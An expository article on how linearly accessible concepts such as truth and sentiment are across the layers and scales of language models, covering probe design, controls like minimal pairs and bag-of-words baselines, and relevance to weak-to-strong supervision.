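# How the linear accessibility of concepts in language models varies with layer and scale, and what it says about weakly supervised students

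## Layers, linear probes and weak supervision

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, from which a simple linear classifier can often identify properties of the text, such as whether a statement is true or a film review is favourable. A concept that a linear classifier can recover in this way is *linearly accessible*. Accessibility varies between layers of the same model and between models. This matters when training a strong model on the imperfect labels of a weaker one, because a strong model that already represents the right concept clearly may need much less help from those labels.

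### From tokens to predictions

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Each token gets a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention step, which brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step, which then processes each vector separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

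Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update, which the model adds to what is already there. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the rule for layer ℓ compactly:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

Here h(ℓ) is the vector for one token after layer ℓ. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far, and whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

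From here on, *activation* means the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. Papers also call this a "hidden state" or "representation"; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats "activation" and "representation" as synonyms. A 32-layer model produces 640 activations for a 20-token sentence, so anyone measuring a concept has to choose which ones to look at.

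After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a large table of weights, to get one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Apart from the rescaling, the map from the last activation to the scores is linear. Pretraining optimizes the next-token prediction made at this output and does not directly reward the model for making truth or sentiment easy to read at layer 15.

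### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system: the probe has adjustable numbers of its own, but fitting it never alters the model. For a yes-or-no concept the probe computes

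score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·x means multiplying each entry of x by the matching weight and adding up the results. A positive score counts as "yes". Researchers usually find w and b by logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights until those probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

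Suppose activations had only two entries, and a probe for truth had w = (1, −1) and b = −1.

| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (4, 1) | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 |
| Two plus two is four | (7, 4) | 7 − 4 − 1 = 2 |
| Paris is in Peru | (2, 3) | 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 |
| Two plus two is nine | (5, 6) | 5 − 6 − 1 = −2 |

The difference between the two entries separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but neither entry does so alone. The first entry is 4 and 7 for the true statements and 2 and 5 for the false ones, so the ranges overlap, as they do for the second entry. Moving from geography to arithmetic adds 3 to both entries, which leaves their difference, and therefore the probe's output, unchanged. On graph paper, the probe is a straight line with the true statements on one side. With 4,000 entries, the line becomes a flat surface in a 4,000-dimensional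 space, but the formula stays the same.

A linear probe with thousands of weights can perfectly fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, including a random one. *Linear accessibility* therefore refers to how well a probe recovers the concept on examples outside its training set.

### Present, accessible, used

Three claims about a concept are easy to confuse. Information about the concept is *present* in an activation x if some function of x, however complicated, could recover it. The information is *linearly accessible* if a function of the form w·x + b could recover it. The model *uses* the information if changing it would change the model's output.

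A concept can be present in a representation without being linearly accessible. For example, suppose two true statements are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and two false ones are at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The rule "true if the two entries are equal" classifies all four correctly, but no straight line separates the true statements from the false ones.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, a small model studied by Nanda and colleagues in 2023 that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other, so the model did contain the information about colour. But the conversion flips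 with every turn, and a linear probe can't capture that pattern. A poor probe result may therefore come from how the experimenter defined the concept.

Alain and Bengio illustrated the same distinction by printing the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion next to the photograph itself. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. A standard theorem of information theory says that processing an input can never add information about it, but processing can make the information far easier to read. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that probe error for the image's category fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

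In a language model, the theorem covers all of a text's activations taken together, but a probe normally reads the activation of one token, and attention can copy information into that token from elsewhere. The *layer profile* is the curve of probe performance from the first layer to the last. When it rises, information may have arrived at the token, or layers may have made information already there easier for the probe to read, and the curve alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

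A probe can show that a property is readable from a model's activations, but it gives no direct evidence that the model uses that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the procedure, because the experimenter trains the probe after the model is finished and nothing checks whether the model relies on what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested reliance by deleting a property from the activations of BERT, an early transformer, and measuring the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much deleting it hurt those predictions.

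Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap at the level of individual features in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B and broke the model's activations into thousands of component features. Of the 100 features that lined up best with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. Earlier work had shown that the probe's direction as a whole affects the model's answers, so the mismatch concerns which features within that direction produce the effect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares probes with models' own replies to questions about which of two events causes the other. It argues that models can encode the direction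 of causation while their yes-or-no answers fail to express it.

Given disputes like these, Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers who claim a concept is linearly represented specify the model, layer, concept and dataset, and whether they mean that the concept can be read out or that the model uses it. The missing evidence about use is probably less damaging for weak supervision than elsewhere, because further training can lead a model to rely on a concept it previously ignored, provided the model already represents it.

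### Size, compute and checkpoints

"Scale" covers several quantities that often grow together. *Model size* is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights inside the network. *Training tokens* are the tokens a model processes during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. *Pretraining compute* is the arithmetic this takes, and a common approximation is

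compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text, but it is close enough for most comparisons. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations. A model with 70 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens needs the same number, but truth may not be equally readable in both.

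A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during pretraining. The checkpoint halfway through the 7-billion-parameter run has the same number of layers and the same activation length as the finished model, but has been trained with half the compute. Checkpoints let researchers vary the amount of training while holding size fixed, which they cannot do by comparing a small finished model with a large one.

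### Weak supervisors and strong students

People can supervise a model by labelling its answers only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied what happens when the supervisor is less able than the model it supervises, using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model, the *weak supervisor*, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger pretrained model, the *student*, on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels; its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*.

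The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 50%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

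PGR is a ratio, so it is unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. A supervisor at 70%, a student at 71% and a ceiling of 72% also give 50%, though the student's one-point gain may be noise. The ceiling also changes with the student. If a larger student replaces the one in the first example and reaches 82%, with a ceiling of 95%, PGR drops to 48% even though the new student is more accurate.

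Burns and colleagues found that students almost always did better than their supervisors, though the margin varied widely by task. This isn't an obvious result, because a student that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them and have a PGR of zero.

One explanation is *salience*, meaning how prominently a model represents a concept before it trains on the task. The student trains briefly on a limited number of examples, so what it learns depends on which patterns are easy for it to pick up. In the example above, the true concept matches 70% of the labels, while the supervisor's own labeling pattern, quirks included, matches all of them but may take much longer to learn. If pretraining has already given the student a clear representation of the true concept, brief training can tie its answers to that representation, and the noisy labels need only be good enough to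 single it out.

Experiments on ordinary training lend this some support. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several features predicted the labels equally well, networks tended to strengthen one of them, favouring the one that was easiest to decode before training. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that how easily a feature can be extracted after pretraining helps to predict how much it influences a model's decisions after further training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on that result.

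Weak supervision is a harder case than a tie between equally good features, because a student that copies the supervisor's mistakes fits the supervisor's labels better than one that learns the truth. The salience of the true concept therefore has to be compared with the salience of the errors. Burns and colleagues worry that future models, trained on huge amounts of human writing, will represent human behaviour so prominently that copying a human supervisor's errors becomes easy. The student could then learn the errors even if the true concept were highly salient. A probe for the correct answer would not detect this, because it doesn't measure how salient the errors are.

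Burns and colleagues suggested the accuracy of a linear probe as one possible measure of salience. They applied it only to the final layer, just before the unembedding, and left a good definition of salience as an open question. A concept can be linearly accessible without being prominent. If the direction that carries truth shrank to a hundredth of its length, a probe could compensate with weights a hundred times larger and its accuracy would hardly change, although most people would say the concept had become less prominent. Separately, studies of language models have more often found the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network than at its end. Probing only the final layer could therefore understate what a model represents, and by different amounts in small and large models.

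The first question is which layer's probe results to rely on, and whether those results can be compared across models of different sizes or across different points in one model's pretraining. The second is whether greater accessibility makes students better. Larger models tend to have more accessible concepts, and on many language tasks they also recover more of the performance gap. But they differ from smaller models in many other ways, so size could explain both trends even if accessibility does not improve the students.

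## Building the test: examples, token position, probe and controls

Both questions depend on probe scores, and a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the concept. Most of those reasons come from the examples, so practitioners should spend the most effort on the examples.

### Examples

If harmful requests come from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another, a probe trained to tell them apart can use differences in vocabulary and phrasing as well as in harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on several such combinations and classified more than 98% of held-out requests correctly. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases and has no access to the model, got above 95% on most of the same combinations.

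The problem is widespread. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) ran a word-count classifier on 14 public safety datasets and got AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

The usual remedy is the *minimal pair*, two examples that share every word except those that decide the label. Wu and Wei built six datasets this way. One pairs the true sentence "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with the false sentence "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". The shared words occur once under each label, so a classifier can't use them to tell the labels apart. Wu and Wei also took each false answer from a true fact about someone else, so "Marine Corps" appears in true statements too. To get the label right, a classifier needs information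 about whether the name and the answer belong together.

That second precaution is easy to overlook. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) includes a set of minimal pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", where the swapped word alone gives away the label. Word counts alone predicted the label with 86% accuracy on those pairs, and with 80% accuracy on sentiment pairs that swapped words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Accuracy was only 63% on moral pairs that swapped mild words whose moral weight depends on context, and 59% on pairs that differ in grammar.

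Some surface cues to the correct answer can remain even in carefully constructed examples. Wu and Wei removed facts in which the subject and the answer share a word, yet a classifier given one statement at a time still reached an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names. In one pair, the options for Genichi Kawakami's given name are "Gen'ichi" and "Angelo", so the spelling alone is enough to identify the correct answer.

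A probe for truth may instead track probability, because true sentences tend to be likely. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of simple statements about cities and the log-probability that Meta's LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, since the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Because the correlation changes sign, a probe trained on both sets gains little from tracking probability.

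Both halves of a pair have to go on the same side of the split between training and test examples. Otherwise, the probe will have learned the test sentence's shared words with the opposite label. Reblitz-Richardson keeps pairs together for this reason. Wu and Wei hold out entire relations, so a probe for truth might be trained on birthplaces and tested on record labels. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, groups prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and tests each probe on a group it was not trained on.

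### Token position

Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens. The activation for "Tokyo" is therefore the same in "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in Poland", so no probe at that token could detect whether the statement is true.

Probes commonly read the last token because its activation can draw on the whole text, but it matters which token comes last. Marks and Tegmark copied activations from a true prompt into a false one and watched for changes in the model's verdict. In LLaMA-2-13B, the activations that affected the verdict included those over the statement's final word and over the full stop after it. They probed the full stop because it is the same token every time, whereas activations over the final word sometimes clustered by the word itself, with all the statements ending in "China" together whether true or false. They also noticed that the largest LLaMA-2 model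 relied on the full stop less consistently. This complicates comparisons between sizes, since a probe at a position that works well for a 13B model may understate what a 70B model represents.

Chat models offer another fixed position to read. Wu and Wei present each statement as a user's message and read the last token of the template that follows it. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, reads the last token before the model starts its reply. This position makes sense when the label describes the kind of reply that follows.

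Taking the mean over all tokens removes the need to choose one position. It suits concepts that are spread through a text, such as topic or tone, but dilutes concepts that a few words decide. If only the last two tokens of a 20-token sentence can reflect the label, the other 18 add unrelated variation to the mean. Tsatsos compromises by averaging the last eight tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared the last token, the mean and the maximum (the largest value of each entry across tokens) on sentences from company reports and news. The best probe for environmental content used the last token, and the best probes for social and governance content used the maximum. This pattern isn't obvious from the concepts themselves, so it is reasonable to choose the method on validation data and report results for the alternatives.

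A more precise option is to probe the span where the label is decided. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this for 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. "These dogs likes to jump", for example, becomes ungrammatical at "likes". They trained separate probes on the token before the deciding word, on the word itself and on the final punctuation mark. The earlier token served as a control, because the ungrammatical sentence contains no error by that point, and probes there did no better than noise. Probes on the final punctuation succeeded on more kinds of grammatical error, but where probes succeeded, those on the deciding word were more accurate on average.

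Probing the token before the deciding word is an underused control. It takes almost no extra work, and if the probe beats chance there, it must be using something other than the concept.

### The probe

Logistic regression turns the linear score w·x + b into a probability:

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

It then chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimize

−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] + λ‖w‖²

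The sum runs over the training examples, and y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, there is no best solution when the two classes are linearly separable, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. The experimenter has to choose λ without looking at the test examples, usually by a second round of cross-validation within the training set.

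The *difference-in-means* probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs only two averages:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, score = θ·x

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the positive and negative examples. If the experimenter first subtracts the overall mean from every activation, and the classes are the same size, the cut-off between them is zero.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose activations have two entries. Truth shifts the first up or down by 1, and the fame of the city, which is unrelated to truth, shifts both up or down by 2.

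| Statement | Activation | Difference in means, θ = (2, 0) | Logistic regression, w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, famous city | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, obscure city | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, famous city | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, obscure city | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0), which is exactly the direction in which truth moves the activations. But fame also moves them along this direction, and by more than truth does, so a cut-off at zero misclassifies two of the four statements. Logistic regression with a negligible penalty finds the direction (1, −1), 45 degrees away. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the effect of fame and classifies all four statements correctly. A heavy penalty would pull the weights back towards the difference in means.

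Marks and Tegmark describe a correction for this interference:

score = θ·Σ⁻¹x

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means, which measures how strongly the entries vary together for reasons other than the label. If we add a little noise to the example so that Σ has an inverse, the corrected direction is almost (1, −1) again. The correction is only safe on data like the training data, because the weights that cancel the effect of fame there might not cancel it in a dataset where fame affects the activations differently.

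Logistic regression is the more natural choice for measuring how well a linear probe can recover a concept, since a difference-in-means probe can do badly merely because some unrelated feature is strong. The evidence leans toward difference in means for finding the direction that the model itself uses. Marks and Tegmark trained both probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction moved the model's true-or-false output 77% of the way to its value for a true statement, against 13% for logistic regression. In the 70B model the figures were 58% and 55%, so the advantage may depend largely on model size.

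In the same experiments, difference-in-means probes classified about as well as logistic regression on the two larger models but worse on the 7B model. The measured increase in truth's accessibility with scale would therefore be steeper with difference-in-means probes than with logistic regression.

The difference in means is relatively stable when there are few examples. Jalal-Kamali fitted it separately on two halves of a set of 100 prompts, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.29 for a penalized regression, although both methods separated unseen prompts about equally well. Evidently, quite different directions can give similar scores, so a good score is weak evidence that a probe has found *the* direction for a concept.

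*Contrast pairs* allow a third approach. A contrast pair is a statement and its opposite, and the probe learns from the relation between their two activations. Contrast-consistent search, which Marks and Tegmark tested alongside the other methods, needs no labels. It looks for a probe that minimizes

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations of a statement and its negation. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The method can't determine which end of the resulting direction means "true", so the experimenter has to supply that. Any other property that differs between the two sides fits equally well, including the presence of the word "not", unless the experimenter first subtracts each side's average activation.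 For labelled data it offers little that the simpler probes don't, and its accuracy in Marks and Tegmark's tests was similar.

### The score

Accuracy, the share of examples a probe classifies correctly, depends on the cut-off and on how common each class is. Jalal-Kamali had 42 examples of one class and 58 of the other, so always guessing the larger class would have given 58%. The study instead reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which chance is 50% however many examples each class has.

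AUROC needs no cut-off, because it depends only on how the scores rank. For the difference-in-means probe in the table above, accuracy is 50%. The true statement scores higher in three of the four comparisons between a true and a false statement, so the AUROC is 0.75. If each true statement is compared only with the false one of equal fame, the probe ranks both pairs correctly and scores 100%. All three are legitimate measures of the same probe on the same data, so "the probe reached 75%" means very little unless the reader knows which measure was used. Li and Kim report both the accuracy at a fixed cut-off and the share of minimal pairs ranked correctly.

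*Probe error* is 1 − AUROC. Wu and Wei prefer it because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so improvements near 1 look deceptively small. Raising AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.71 cuts the error by about 3%. This difference matters most for large models, whose scores tend to be close to 1.

### Controls

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and see how well it scores. Jalal-Kamali, with 8,192 entries per activation and only 100 prompts, reran the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. From layer 16 onward, the real score beat all 200 shuffled scores. Li and Kim also required real probes to beat shuffled ones by at least five percentage points, a margin they based on the noise at the token before the deciding word. Shuffling guards against overfitting and lucky choices, but a probe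 that only detects keywords will still pass easily, because shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a stricter version for tasks that label every word, such as marking parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn this *control task* only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it was barely more accurate on parts of speech but much better at memorizing tags.

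Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

Two papers raise good objections to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the control is purely a memorization task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that ranked as the most selective on other tests ranked as the least selective on a control task. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe learn random tags, since an activation that clearly encodes word identity makes the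 control easier to learn. Low selectivity can therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe.

When a concept belongs to a whole text rather than a word, the experimenter can assign random labels to the values of whichever nuisance variable worries them most. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether activations taken from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe might merely detect position. One control gives every position a random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Real probes beat the second control by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something besides position. A study of truth could use the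 same controls for topic or sentence template.

The control that most often changes the conclusion is the *bag-of-words baseline*, a classifier of the same kind as the probe but trained on word counts instead of activations. Researchers usually weight the counts with TF-IDF, which makes rare words matter more. Tsatsos built baselines from single words, word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length, and compared the probes with the best one, which used character sequences. On prompts designed to share alarming words, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the baseline's. On an independent set, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, and the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

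How much a word-count baseline explains depends on the concept. Hazenoot and colleagues found that for governance content, word counts reached 85.6% accuracy and the best probe 86.4%, so the activations added almost nothing. For environmental content, the figures were 88.3% and 95.1%. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking, and less on sentiment, where negation and sarcasm matter. The toxicity baseline dropped from 0.90 to 0.84 when it had 500 labels instead of about 5,000, so a fair comparison gives the baseline as many labels as the probe.

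A probe can beat the baseline and still rely on features specific to its dataset. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a sentiment probe back to the model features it relies on, and found that the most informative one was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts. That feature seemed to track the kind of text rather than its sentiment. Such a feature does no harm while every example is a film review, but it may shift all the probe's scores when the kind of text changes.

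Experimenters can check for this directly with a transfer test, in which they train the probe on some constructions and test it on another that shares almost none of their cue words. Reblitz-Richardson's moral probe reached 85% accuracy in this test, about the same as on the constructions it was trained on, while a bag-of-words classifier fell to 60%. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and in the 13B and 70B models these probes correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely text, and those did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. These results are strong evidence that the truth probes pick up more than vocabulary or plausibility.

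Failed transfer is harder to interpret. One of Wang and colleagues' probes, on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, fell from 99.4% accuracy on familiar data to 0.0% on HarmBench, a set of only harmful requests, all of which it classified as benign. The probe may have failed to detect harm at all, or the new requests could have scored lower overall, putting the harmful ones below the old cut-off. Accuracy on a single class can't distinguish these explanations, but an AUROC computed on harmful and benign requests from the new source would help.

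### A small model reading the same text

Another control is to train the same kind of probe on a much smaller model. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests whose framing conflicted mildly with its trained values. The model answered 42 of them with a clarifying question or a similar detour. A probe on its activations from before the reply began predicted which requests would get such an answer, with a balanced accuracy that peaked at 0.866.

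An identically configured probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which had never produced these replies, reached 0.72. It must have used information in the prompts, so the first probe's score does not by itself show that it had found the large model's decision. Jalal-Kamali's explanation is that the requests that drew a clarifying question were more ambiguous to begin with. The small model's result accounts for 0.22 of the large model's 0.366 above chance, or 60%.

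The remaining gap of about 14 points might be specific to the 70B model. With so few examples, each figure has a standard error of roughly four points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. Some of it may also exist because a larger model represents the same prompt in more detail, as Jalal-Kamali acknowledges. Intervening on the model's activations gave better evidence. Removing the difference-in-means direction reduced the detours on 50 test prompts from 21 to 9, while removing a random direction reduced them only to 19.

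The small-model control works because the label describes something the large model did. But truth and sentiment are properties of the text, and a 1B model may represent them reasonably well itself. For those concepts, the small model's score is one of the results being compared across scale, so the baseline has to come from word counts and shuffled labels. Those controls need to be repeated for every model, since larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which give the probe more weights to memorize with.

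### What a report of probe accuracy must state

- The exact model and checkpoint, the layer, and how the experimenter chose that layer
- The concept as the labels define it, with a sample pair and the source of the labels
- The number of training and test examples, and the share in each class
- The unit of the split: single examples, pairs, templates or whole topics
- The token or tokens read, and any prompt or chat template around the text
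- The type of probe, any rescaling of the activations, and how the experimenter set the penalty
- The measure (accuracy, balanced accuracy, AUROC or pairs ranked correctly), its chance level, and its spread over seeds or folds
- The score with shuffled labels, from a rerun of the whole procedure
- The best text-only baseline on the same split, with the same number of labels
- At least one result on examples that share neither template nor cue words with the training set
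- For a label that describes a model's behaviour, the score of the same probe on a small model that reads the same text

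## Measuring every layer: where truth, sentiment and other concepts are most readable

A layer profile records the score of the same test at every layer, with everything else held fixed. A 32-layer model gives 33 scores if the token embeddings count as layer 0. Scores usually rise from near chance, level off, and sometimes dip towards the last layers. The common claim that concepts are most readable in the middle layers has good evidence for truth, weaker evidence for sentiment, and poor evidence for labels that describe what the model is about to write.

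### The start of the curve and its summary numbers

Layer 0 provides a built-in control, because if both sentences of a minimal pair end in the same token, that token's embedding is the same in both and a probe there can't beat chance. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested true and false sentences with and without a closing full stop. The AUROC at layer 0 was 0.5 with the full stop but averaged 0.534 across six models without it, because the last token was then the answer itself. This leak was small, but it also changed the results at later layers, where a single direction now seemed to capture nearly everything a full linear probe could.

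Averaging over tokens removes this control. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) includes a probe, trained on Llama-3-8B, for whether a text is about ambition. Its accuracy was close to 50% on the last token's embedding but 87% on the average of all the embeddings, because that average is roughly a bag of words. A profile that starts at 87% has little room to rise, so its flatness reflects the vocabulary of the examples more than anything the layers do.

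Some researchers count the embeddings as layer 0, while others give that number to the first block. In a 16-layer model, this difference shifts the relative depth by about six percentage points. The last layer's stored activations may also not be comparable with the rest, because some software saves them after the model's final rescaling. The relative depths below are the reported layer number divided by the number of layers, so differences of a few points are not meaningful.

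Researchers often reduce the curve to one or two numbers. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses the depth of the highest point and a *centre of mass*, the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

CoM = Σ l·a(l) / Σ a(l)

Here a(l) is the accuracy at layer l, and dividing the result by the highest layer number puts it between 0 and 1. The measure's weakness is that it counts chance-level accuracy as mass. For example, if a yes-or-no probe scores 50%, 50%, 60%, 90% and 90% on layers 0 to 4, the centre of mass is 0.59, near the middle of the network. Subtracting the 50% expected from guessing moves it to 0.83. Anyone using the measure on binary concepts should subtract chance first.

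Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, look for turning points instead. Their *jumping point* is the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. Their *converging point* is meant to mark where accuracy levels off, but the paper defines it as the last layer whose accuracy is within 3% of the previous layer's. If accuracy levels off early and stays flat, that is the final layer. A more useful definition would be the first layer after which every change stays below 3%. Even this definition can miss a slow climb. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90% in 20 steps, each a relative increase of just under 3%, the curve has no jumping point and its converging point is the first layer.

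### Truth

Vicidomini's survey is the widest, covering 14 models of about 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It uses 250 minimal pairs from CounterFact, a dataset that includes obscure facts such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure. For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted the false sentence's activation from the true one's, then used the direction along which these differences were largest overall as the probe. The best layer was between 36% and 63% of the way through the network in all 14 models, and between 45% and 58% in 11 of them.

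The 14 models aren't independent, though. Three are versions of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and all peak at layer 17 of 36. The base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B both peak at layer 12 of 26. This is some evidence that further training on code or instructions doesn't move the peak. The peak layers also depend on the single-direction probe used to find them. Logistic regression scored up to 0.15 higher at those layers, and its best layer could be different.

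The heights of the peaks vary more between models than their positions. At the chosen layers, the AUROC of logistic regression ran from 0.64 in OLMo-2-1B to 0.90 in Llama-3.2-3B. Part of this variation comes from differences in which facts the models have learned. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact facts, and the probe at its layer 16 reached 0.854. On 45 pairs about capitals, chemical symbols and other common facts, a probe at the same layer reached 0.989. A low truth curve can therefore mean that the model hasn't learned the facts, in which case choosing another layer won't help.

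In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) instructed four chat models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or reject statements. They took each model's activation just before the reply and labelled it by whether the instructed answer was correct. Each statement appears with both answers, so a probe can't infer the label from the statement or the answer alone. Across eight sets of material, including political fact-checks, film plots and legal bills, probe accuracy usually peaked in the middle layers. Two linear probes, logistic regression and a support vector machine, did best. A small neural network did worse, so the simplicity of the linear probes probably doesn't explain the low scores in early layers.

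Adarsh and colleagues also compared the true-minus-false difference with and without supporting text in the prompt. In the early layers, the two differences were almost perpendicular. In Llama-3.1-8B, they began to align around layer 9 and were most aligned near layer 15 of 32. In the two smallest models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, alignment peaked later, between layers 20 and 25. This comparison measures the stability of the truth direction rather than probe accuracy, but the best-aligned layers are in much the same part of the network.

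The classifier in *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the middle layers of Llama-3-8B were the most predictive, and the 94% came from layer 12 of 32, a relative depth of 0.38.

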